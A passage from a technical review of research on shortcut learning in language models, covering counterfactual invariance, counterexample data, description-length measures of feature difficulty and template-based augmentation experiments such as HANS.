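| Support vector machine | edited | about −11 | −28.7 |
| Support vector machine | unedited | about −10 | +1.5 |
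| BERT | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The edited words clearly matter more for Yelp. But removing the words that express sentiment would be expected to do harm on any account, so the result for unedited words is more informative. Noise in the unedited words slightly helped the simpler model on Yelp and considerably hurt BERT.

In NLI, Kaushik and colleagues added noise to words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. This lowered BERT's score on data from other sources by 21 to 32 points, compared with 2 to 6 points when they added noise to the other words. However, they had kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, so noise in the highlighted words often replaced more of the text. They call their analysis speculative. Their results support the claim that people can identify the words that matter, but not that a model trained on edited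 examples will use those words correctly.

### Counterfactual invariance

Some theory starts from the attribute that a model should ignore. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this attribute Z. They write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

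f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases with probability zero. This is an idealised version of the invariance that paraphrase data is meant to teach.

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show. The right pattern depends on how the data came about:

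- If the label causes the text, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and a common cause links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.
- If the text causes the label, and the link comes from how people selected the examples, the first condition applies again, provided that the association is purely spurious.

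Training a model to satisfy the wrong independence condition can make it less accurate. Suppose 60% of contradictions and 20% of entailments in an NLI dataset contain a negation. A perfect classifier will answer "contradiction" more often when there is a negation, so its predictions are not independent of negation overall. Penalizing that dependence would push the classifier towards errors. Its predictions are independent of negation within each label, which is the right condition here because the crowd workers wrote their sentences to fit a label.

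In experiments with BERT on MultiNLI, a penalty based on the within-label condition greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with little loss of overall accuracy. The other penalty brought no improvement. On Amazon reviews, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to the attribute that should not have affected them. Counterexamples can avoid this conflict between the two conditions by making negation equally common under every label, so that a perfect classifier satisfies both.

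Under further assumptions, invariance also guarantees something about new data. Suppose the causal relations and label frequencies stay the same, and only the spurious link between Z and the label changes. Then the most accurate invariant predictor on the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor on the new data. A predictor that isn't invariant might still be more accurate on the new data.

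The statistical conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that, for a yes-or-no predictor, these conditions put no bound on how often a change in Z changes the prediction. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for half of all texts, whatever the value of Z. It may be ignoring Z, or it may be reversing its answer on every text when Z changes, with half the texts going from "yes" to "no" and half from "no" to "yes", which leaves the overall frequency the same.

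Edited pairs can distinguish them, since researchers can run the classifier on both versions of a text. This gives counterexamples an advantage over statistical penalties, but only if someone writes the second version correctly.

### Editors who guess the context

*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) examines what happens when the editor misjudges how a text was produced. In its example, a classifier must predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers write in a positive tone about products they like and a negative tone about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like.

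Suppose an editor has to rewrite a positive review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite. There is a 90% chance that the reviewer liked the product, so the editor assumes this and writes a negative version. Mouli and colleagues call such an editor, whether a person or a program, a *context-guessing machine*. A classifier trained on the original and the rewrite learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the correct rewrite would have been neutral, and the classifier has learned nothing about neutral reviews.

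The example works only if the training data contains no neutral reviews. If it contained one, the same editor would correctly attribute it to a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product and rewrite it in a positive tone, and that pair would supply the missing link. Neutral reviews are only 5% of the total in this example, so a small dataset might lack them, but a large one probably wouldn't. Independently of this example, Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the context never imposes more invariance than considering every context, and they give a separate linear example in which it imposes strictly less.

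Their remedy is to have editors work from several plausible contexts instead of only the most likely one. This seems practical for sarcasm, but someone must list the contexts first.

### Words that should predict nothing

These accounts all assume that someone can identify which features are spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general rule that no single word should predict the label in a language task. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. The paper defines a *competency problem* as one in which p(y | x_i) is uniform over the labels for every individual feature x_i, so all the information about the label lies in combinations of features.

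Real datasets depart from this because people write and select the examples. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as rejection. A person draws an example from an unbiased source and, if word i appears with a negative label, discards it with probability r_i. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with a positive label is then

1 / (2 − r_i).

With r_i = 0.5, the share is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share unchanged but makes its difference from chance easier to detect. A rejection rate of 0.1 gives a share of 52.6%, which is indistinguishable from chance in 100 examples but about five standard errors above chance in 10,000. In SNLI, their test flags many ordinary words, including "for", "to" and "near". When a model fine-tuned on SNLI was given a single word as input, the average probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the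 words most associated with that label than for the least associated ones.

The rule has an implication for editing. Suppose "amazing" has a positive label two-thirds of the time, and editors change other words but leave it in place. If a share s of the edits change the label, then the share of positive labels among the edited texts that contain "amazing" is

(2/3)(1 − s) + (1/3)s.

When every edit changes the label, this is one-third, so the bias has merely reversed. When half of the edits do, it is exactly one-half. Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version and recommend that edits change the label about half the time, whichever words they alter. Their data fits this. For the BoolQ contrast sets, the median word had a sensitivity s of 0.43, and the edits removed nearly all the significant associations. For IMDb, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews had about as many associations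 as the originals.

This is compatible with Joshi and He's model, in which every edit changes the label, because Gardner and colleagues are describing the edited texts alone. If researchers train on originals and edits together, an untouched word that appears in positive texts two-thirds of the time in one half and one-third of the time in the other is balanced overall. Both results assume that edits don't favour particular words, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human editing of real text can't meet their independence assumptions.

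Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that a word's correlation with the label doesn't determine whether a model should ignore it. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged. Conversely, suppose "is great", "isn't great", "is awful" and "isn't awful" are equally common. No single word predicts the sentiment, but swapping "great" for "awful" or "is" for "isn't" reverses it. Balancing words across labels is therefore different from making a model invariant to them, and choosing between the two requires knowledge of the task.

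### What the idealised models leave out

The last example also shows a limit of the linear model. Every word in those four phrases has zero correlation with the label, so a least-squares classifier would give each word a weight of zero, even though the words together determine the label. A linear classifier over single words cannot represent a negation that reverses the rest of the sentence. NLI depends on such combinations, so the guarantee for complete edits doesn't directly apply to it.

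In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) draw a related distinction between cues that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, and cues that are often necessary but not sufficient for it, such as negation and word overlap in NLI. Removing "not" from a contradiction will often change the label, so a model should not be invariant to negation.

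Balancing is not enough for necessary cues either. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on pairs with high word overlap and equal numbers of each label. It did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks, the model performed about as well on pairs without the cue as on pairs with it. They suggest that pairs with high and low overlap require different knowledge, which balancing doesn't supply.

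For counterexample data, the theory's most important omission is that real edits rarely change only the robust features. In Joshi and He's model, suppose the edit also shifts a spurious feature by yd, where y is the original label (±1). The feature's covariance with the label, over originals and edits together, is then −d/2 whatever it was before, so it is zero only if d is zero. If the shift is −2yμ_s, the old shortcut is as strong as before. If the feature originally had no relation to the label, any consistent shift creates one. An editor who inserts "not" whenever they need a contradiction creates a shortcut this way. Joshi and He's proof assumes that d is zero, which their own experiments on human-edited data call into question.

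A newer guarantee for language models needs a similar assumption. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on pairs of answers that differ in one relevant attribute, such as factual accuracy. Reward models score a language model's answers during its training. In their theorem, the number of spurious attributes affects the error only through its logarithm. Raising the total number of attributes from 100 to 10,000 would require only about twice as many examples to keep the relevant part of the error constant. This is encouraging because nobody can list every spurious attribute in advance.

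But the theorem requires perfect edits that change one relevant attribute and hold the others fixed. It also requires that relevant attributes don't affect spurious ones. Srivastava and colleagues note that making an answer clearer can change its length, which would violate this condition. Partly for this reason, they add pairs in which both answers are irrelevant to the question and should receive equal scores.

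Most of these results also concern the best possible solution, often assuming unlimited data. When several rules fit a finite training set, which one a neural network learns can depend on how easily it can extract the features each rule uses.

Finally, every guarantee is relative to the labels. A robust feature is defined as one that keeps its relation to the label, so perfect edits teach a model to judge whatever the annotators judged. In NLI and fact-checking, annotators do not judge whether a claim is true of the world.

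## Experiments with planted cues

To find out which of several possible rules a network learns, researchers can plant a shortcut cue and control how often it agrees with the label. They can then test whether counterexamples change the model's behaviour and measure how many are needed.

### Two kinds of counterexample

Jha and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind. Their networks labelled sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The intended feature, which alone determined the label, was one of four patterns of increasing difficulty:

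- The sequence contains a 1.
- It begins with a repeated number.
- Its first number equals its last.
- It contains a repeated number somewhere, side by side.

The starting data consisted of 200,000 sequences. Half had both the shortcut and the intended pattern and were labeled 1, and half had neither and were labeled 0, so the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. Jha and colleagues then introduced two types of counterexample. *Shortcut-only* examples contained a 2 but lacked the pattern, so their label was 0. *Intended-only* examples had the pattern without a 2, so their label was 1.

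They trained 1,191 models, all small recurrent networks with no pretraining, on different mixtures. The patterns in the test sequences used numbers that had not appeared in those patterns during training. A network tested on a repeated 3, for example, had never seen 3 repeated, so it could not succeed by memorising pairs.

Jha and colleagues regressed accuracy on the logarithm of the number of counterexamples of each type. Shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on shortcut-only test cases (coefficient 0.37) but had no detectable effect on intended-only cases (0.03). Intended-only examples improved accuracy on intended-only cases (0.46) and slightly lowered it on shortcut-only cases (−0.14). The regressions also control for the mix of labels and for how well the shortcut predicts the label. Counterexamples work partly by changing those quantities, so the coefficients are a better guide to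 the direction of each effect than to its size.

These figures average over all four patterns, including the easiest, which the networks learned almost immediately. A second regression lets the effects differ by pattern. Summing its terms gives the following coefficients for the three harder patterns.

| Intended pattern | Shortcut-only examples: effect on shortcut-only cases | Shortcut-only examples: effect on intended-only cases | Intended-only examples: effect on shortcut-only cases | Intended-only examples: effect on intended-only cases |
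|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a repeat | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| First equals last | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Repeat anywhere | 0.48 | −0.10 | −0.32 | 0.60 |

Each type of counterexample mainly corrected the errors it illustrated. For the "repeat anywhere" pattern, networks trained with zero or ten intended-only examples did not improve on intended-only cases, no matter how many shortcut-only examples they received. This is discouraging because most applied work adds shortcut-only examples.

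### Exchanging one rule for another

Simple decision rules can explain these results. The table shows which cases each rule gets right, with the correct label in the column headings.

| Decision rule | 2 and pattern (1) | Neither (0) | 2 only (0) | Pattern only (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Answer 0 if there is no 2, otherwise check the pattern | right | right | right | wrong |
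| Answer 1 if there is a 2, otherwise check the pattern | right | right | wrong | right |
| Always answer 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Check only the pattern | right | right | right | right |

A network gets every shortcut-only example right if it answers 0 when there is no 2 and checks the pattern otherwise, so adding more of these examples gives training no errors to correct. The network has learned to detect the intended feature (the pattern), but it uses that feature only when the shortcut (a 2) is present. Intended-only examples have a similar weakness, because a network can get them all right and still answer 1 whenever there is a 2.

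Jha and colleagues report that with up to about 2,000 counterexamples, or 1% of the training data, the networks mostly switched from one rule based on the number 2 to another. For example, a network might stop treating a 2 as sufficient for label 1 but still treat its absence as sufficient for label 0. The networks moved towards the intended pattern only when the training data contained more counterexamples.

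Small numbers of shortcut-only examples also lowered accuracy on sequences with both features (a coefficient of −0.44), perhaps because some networks stopped using the shortcut before they could detect the pattern. When intended-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding shortcut-only examples sometimes lowered accuracy on intended-only sequences. Jha and colleagues suspect that these networks had started to rely on particular pairs of numbers that predicted the label in training but not in the test. If so, the counterexamples had led them to a new shortcut.

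The number of counterexamples needed depended heavily on the pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, with counterexamples split evenly between the two types, ten were enough when the pattern was "contains a 1". For the harder patterns, errors did not reach zero until counterexamples made up about a third of the training data. In that earlier version, the number needed also often did not depend on the size of the training set. The final version uses only one size, so its results cannot separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their share.

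### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

Researchers can measure how hard a pattern is by its *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the inputs. This is a better measure than accuracy alone, because a network may eventually reach high accuracy on both an easy feature and a hard one.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain how to calculate it with an *online code*. A sender has the inputs and the labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. They agree on a network, its random seed and its training procedure, then proceed in blocks:

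1. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block without compression, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the same network on that block.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until no labels are left.

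If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and θᵢ is the network trained on the first tᵢ examples, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their inputs), with i running from 1 to S − 1.

Encoding a label takes about 0.01 bits if the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, 1 bit if it gave two labels equal probability, and 6.6 bits if it gave the correct label a probability of 0.01. A feature that the network learns from a few examples therefore has a short description, because most of the labels take few bits to encode.

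In one of Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) predicted parts of speech from one layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, with 93.7% accuracy. A probe for tags that the researchers had assigned to words at random reached 96.3%, so judging by accuracy, the layer seemed to encode the random tags better. Description length ranked the two more sensibly, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The measure is still in use, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) considers it particularly suitable for studying fine-tuning because it doesn't require a separate estimate of a network's complexity.

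In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to the number sequences, training the whole network instead of a probe. The examples below are shortened.

| Intended pattern | Example | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 |
| Begins with a repeat | 5 5 11 12 2 | 175.74 |
| Repeat anywhere | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242.20 |
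| First equals last | 7 2 11 12 7 | 397.64 |

The shortcut required only about 0.4 kilobits. Two of the patterns required more than the 200 kilobits it would take to send the 200,000 binary labels uncompressed. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to networks that overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes. Difficulty also depends on the set-up. "First equals last" required the most kilobits here, but "repeat anywhere" had the lowest accuracy in Jha and colleagues' regressions.

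### How pretraining changes the dose

Lovering and colleagues proposed that the amount of counterexample data a model needs depends on *relative extractability*, the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

They first tested this on the number sequences, adding just shortcut-only examples. When the pattern was "contains a 1", with a ratio of about 1.3, the network made no errors once these examples were 0.1% of the data. When the pattern was "first equals last", with a ratio of about 0.001, the network still failed even when these examples were a large share of the data. On the harder patterns, the networks eventually recognised the pattern when a 2 was present but not when the 2 was absent, as expected from the decision rules.

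They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 datasets of generated English sentences. In one dataset, the intended feature was subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the shortcut in place.

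For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of shortcut-only examples at which the model became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when relative extractability was higher, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was much easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it without any counterexamples.

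For some models, the shortcut's difficulty alone predicted the dose of counterexamples needed almost as well as the ratio did. For RoBERTa, the dose had a correlation of −0.73 with the shortcut's difficulty but only 0.14 with the grammatical feature's difficulty, probably because the shortcuts varied much more in difficulty than the grammatical features. These correlations do not establish that extractability causes the difference in dose. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing this by training a model to extract a feature more easily, then measuring whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

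A more serious gap in the language experiments is that the tests contained no intended-only sentences, which Lovering and colleagues found difficult to generate. A model could therefore score perfectly by rejecting every sentence without the shortcut and checking the grammar of the rest. The results show how many counterexamples it takes to stop a model from treating the shortcut as sufficient, but not how many it takes to make the model rely on grammar alone.

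Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test in *Learning Which Features Matter*. Their dataset, MSGS, pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while negative sentences have neither. The test sentences have either the "-ing" main verb or "the", but not both, and they come from templates not used in training. A model can therefore pass only by applying the linguistic feature to new sentence frames.

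Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and tested the public RoBERTa-base model, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on ambiguous data, replacing 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of it with counterexamples of both types. The table shows when the models began to favor the linguistic feature overall.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples needed |
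|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | about 0%, but inconsistently |

Most of the models could learn the linguistic features when nothing else predicted the label. Those with little pretraining had difficulty with only two of the four. More pretraining mainly changed which feature a model relied on. The amount of text may not be the only cause, because Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller networks for the smaller corpora.

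The models' preferences also depended on the surface feature. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. In a task that set title case against irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training examples to learn to use the verbs. The models with 100 million and 1 billion words of pretraining needed 100. The models with 1 million words eventually stopped using title case but never learned to use the verbs.

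These amounts are far smaller than the tens of thousands of counterexamples that Jha and colleagues' networks needed for the harder patterns. But pretraining on English exposes a model to many verbs but not to arbitrary patterns of numbers. Warstadt and colleagues point out that natural language inference depends on a combination of syntax, meaning and world knowledge, so a model probably needs more data to learn to prefer the intended feature in that task.

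### Planted cues in current language models

In the experiments on number sequences and grammar, the intended feature predicts every label, so the shortcut cannot help a model that detects that feature perfectly. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, planted a shortcut in a task that is difficult for models. They fine-tuned six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. After each solution they inserted a statement that the user thinks it is correct, thinks it is incorrect, or is unsure.

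The strength of the shortcut, p, is the share of incorrect solutions with the opinion "incorrect". Correct solutions have that opinion with probability 1 − p, and the other two opinions share the rest equally. At p = 0.5, the opinion carries no information about the label. At p = 0.95, it predicts the label for 95% of the examples. The other 5%, about 175 of 3,500, are counterexamples. The test data reverses the association between opinion and label.

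In a second task, models had to tell biographies of attorneys from those of paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. The table gives results for models fine-tuned only on the answers. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example (a correct solution or a paralegal) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The reference models were trained on data in which the shortcut was equally common under both labels.

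| Task | Shortcut strength | Fine-tuned model | Same model, averaged over edits | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.585 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
| Mathematics | 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Occupation | 0.75 | 0.837 | 0.886 | 0.947 |
| Occupation | 0.95 | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

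At p = 0.95 in the mathematics task, a model that used only the opinion would score about 0.05, and the fine-tuned models averaged 0.077. Having 5% counterexamples had very little effect, although 1% or less was enough for most models in MSGS. The likely reason is that the fine-tuned models cannot judge mathematics reliably, so they gain by also using the opinion, as in Kaushik and colleagues' account of measurement error.

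Training on balanced data removed this incentive. The balanced models scored between 0.786 and 0.791 whether the opinion agreed with the label, disagreed with it or was unrelated to it. They had learned to ignore the planted opinions, but the tests used the same three sentences as the training data, so these scores do not show whether the models would ignore an opinion worded differently.

### Removing the shortcut at test time

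The "averaged over edits" column shows the effect of *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, which needs no retraining. For each test item, Matton and colleagues make one version for each value of the shortcut and average the model's predictions. In the mathematics task, the model judges the same solution three times, once with each opinion, so the average doesn't depend on the opinion the item originally had.

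Their theory explains when this should work. Let f(x) be the ideal probability that a solution is correct, judged from its content alone. If the content and the opinion are independent among solutions with the same label, an ideally trained model that sees opinion s has

log-odds = log-odds of f(x) + λ(s), where λ(s) = ln [P(s | correct) / P(s | incorrect)].

Each opinion therefore shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. Averaging the predictions with fixed weights gives the same ranking as f, although the probabilities may be wrong.

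The formula also shows how an apparently neutral phrase can become a cue. At p = 0.95, the opinion "incorrect" divides the odds of a correct solution by 19. The opinion "correct" multiplies them by 19, and so does "unsure", because the data-generation procedure placed "unsure" mostly after correct solutions. Setting every opinion to "unsure" did produce poor probabilities. The average calibration error was 0.451, compared with 0.155 when averaging over all three opinions.

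Averaging also helps to separate losing a shortcut from learning the intended feature. At p = 0.95, it raised the mathematics score from 0.077 to 0.676, still well below the balanced models' 0.791. Without any fine-tuning, the models scored 0.113 on the same test, so they already relied heavily on the user's opinion. Averaging raised their score to 0.609. Since the models trained with the strong shortcut scored higher than this after averaging, they had apparently learned something about judging solutions, but less than the balanced models had.

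The evidence for this is mixed. There was no such gap in the occupation task, where the intended feature is easier. When Matton and colleagues trained the models to predict the problem and solution text as well as the answer, balanced training reached only 0.688 in mathematics, and averaging did about as well at 0.700. They fine-tuned each model with only one random seed, which may explain why averaging did worse on occupations at p = 0.75 than at p = 0.95.

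A more complex version weights each edit by the probability that the model assigns to the edited text. For models trained on the full text, this raised the mathematics score to 0.745, above the score for balanced training. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights carry extra information about the label, because the model assigns a higher probability to the opinion "incorrect" after a solution that looks wrong. For models trained only on the answers, the weighted version scored 0.654, slightly worse than a plain average. The researchers therefore propose three checks on unlabelled data for choosing between weighted and plain averages.

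Removing a shortcut lowers scores on data where the shortcut still works. On test data where the opinion agreed with the label as often as in training, the models trained only on the answers scored 0.964, and averaging lowered the score to 0.676.

### Whether real tasks have such clean features

Experiments with planted cues can establish what causes a model to change its rule, but not whether a real task contains one intended feature for the model to find. Jha and colleagues assume that a single feature perfectly explains the label, and acknowledge that this may never hold for language. They suggest that in natural language inference, a model might only ever find better correlates of meaning. If so, counterexamples could keep moving the model to stronger cues without it reaching a feature that works everywhere.

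Separating features is also hard in practice. The training biographies in Matton and colleagues' source data included 973 female paralegals and 173 male ones, too few men for some of the shortcut strengths they wanted. They had a language model rewrite biographies to change the subject's gender, and a second model checked the results. They used equal numbers of rewritten biographies for the two occupations, because if most had been about paralegals, any trace of the rewriting could have become a new shortcut.

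## Counterexamples generated from templates in natural language inference

Researchers can't vary one feature at a time in real inference data, but generating sentences from templates gives them some of that control. McCoy and colleagues used templates to build HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, as a test, and then used the same templates to make training data.

### Three shortcuts and thirty templates

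HANS tests three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. Each is a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Shortcut | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails anything made only of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
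| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

MultiNLI offers little evidence against any of them. For example, 1,274 of its training examples support the subsequence shortcut and 72 contradict it.

HANS tests three shortcuts, each with five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails. Each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. The only labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that were plausible as both subject and object, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting odd sentences such as "The book read the student". They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions.

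BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it correctly labeled 95% to 99% of the examples where a shortcut works and 4% to 16% of those where the shortcut fails. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so the shortcuts do not explain their errors.

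### Training on the templates

McCoy and colleagues then generated another 30,000 examples from the same thirty templates and added them to MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples. BERT now scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4%, compared with 84.1%). A simpler model that ignores word order still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap cases right, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell six points.

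The test sentences were new but came from the same templates as the added training data, so McCoy and colleagues acknowledged that the models might have memorised those templates. To check, they ran five further experiments, each time withholding six of the thirty templates from training and testing the model on those six.

Averaged over these experiments, BERT's results were much more modest. Its accuracy on withheld non-entailed templates was 56%, compared with 12% for BERT trained on MultiNLI alone, but its accuracy on withheld entailed templates fell from about 98% to 73%. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 55% to 64%, whereas BERT scored about 100% when it had trained on every template.

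### The passives

HANS has one entailed and one non-entailed template with a passive premise:

- "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors."
- "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers."

The table shows BERT's accuracy on each, depending on which of the two templates its added training data contained.

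| Passive templates in the added data | Entailed passives | Non-entailed passives |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | 100% | 0% |
| Non-entailed only | 0% | in training |
| Entailed only | in training | 0% |
| Both | about 100% | about 100% |

The second row is the most informative. Before the additional training, BERT answered every entailed passive correctly, perhaps only because the overlap shortcut happened to give the right answer. After training on data that included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, it got every entailed passive wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. This rule is like the one in the invented example, where "It is not the case that" signals entailment. The three other models they tested also scored 0% on both kinds of withheld passive.

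The third row is weak evidence on its own, since BERT already failed on non-entailed passives. The last row suggests a remedy, which is to include both templates in the training data. The word "by" and the passive verb then appear equally often with each label, so BERT has to use the order of the nouns to tell the labels apart, at least within this sentence frame.

### Transfers that succeeded

In some experiments, McCoy and colleagues withheld both the entailed and the non-entailed version of a construction. These cases are the most useful because a model that always gives the same answer will fail one of the versions. The table shows BERT's accuracy without HANS-like data and with HANS-like data that excluded the construction.

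| Withheld construction | Non-entailed | Entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening adverb ("Probably", "Certainly") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause ("The actors that danced") | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Clause under a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
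| Main clause beside "unless" or "although" | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |

The first three constructions transferred well. BERT learned, for instance, that "The artists saw the authors" follows from "Certainly the artists saw the authors" but not from "Probably the artists saw the authors". McCoy and colleagues think that training on the other templates made BERT less likely to accept every clause in the premise, so it relied on the meaning of the adverb.

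The fifth row shows why a test should include both entailment and non-entailment cases. BERT scored 100% on "unless" clauses but also rejected nearly every inference from "because" clauses, so it had apparently learned to answer "non-entailment" to both.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an outside dataset of comparatives, a construction that HANS doesn't contain. In one shortened example, the premise is "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and the hypothesis is "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". Training on the HANS-like examples raised accuracy on short non-entailed comparatives from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. Accuracy on entailed comparatives stayed at 100%, so BERT was not simply rejecting more inferences. This is good evidence that BERT learned something broader than the thirty templates, but the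 effect of length suggests that what it learned still depended partly on the form of the training sentences.

### Whether the model already has the syntax

BERT's failures on word order are puzzling, since it does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to identify the subject. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compares two explanations. The *representational inadequacy hypothesis* is that pretraining did not give BERT the syntactic information it needs. The *missed connection hypothesis* is that BERT has the information but does not use it, because few MultiNLI examples indicate that inference depends on syntax.

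The two hypotheses predict different effects of counterexamples. If BERT is only missing the connection, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. If it lacks the information, it will have to learn each construction separately and from many more examples.

The most successful data came from swapping subjects and objects. Min and colleagues used a hypothesis from MultiNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as a new premise. They paired it with the swapped sentence, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data. Some labels were wrong, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. Accuracy on MultiNLI still stayed at 84%.

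On the HANS examples where the overlap shortcut fails, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% for the three set sizes. About 400 pairs produced most of the gain, far fewer than the 30,000 that McCoy and colleagues had added. The table gives results for the largest set, and its last column averages the two before it.

| Construction | Non-entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
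| Swapped subject and object | 19% → 100% | no such template | |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 71% → 88% |
| Relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunction | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 74% |
| Passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 51% → 40% |

Every added pair had high word overlap and a label of non-entailment, so BERT could have improved on non-entailed cases just by rejecting more inferences. The losses on entailed cases suggest that this partly happened. But a simple shift towards one answer would tend to lower the entailed scores as much as it raised the others, and the gains were much larger than the losses for prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, even though the added data contained only swaps. Accuracy on a second entailed template with relative clauses, not shown in the table, fell further, from 98% to 76%.

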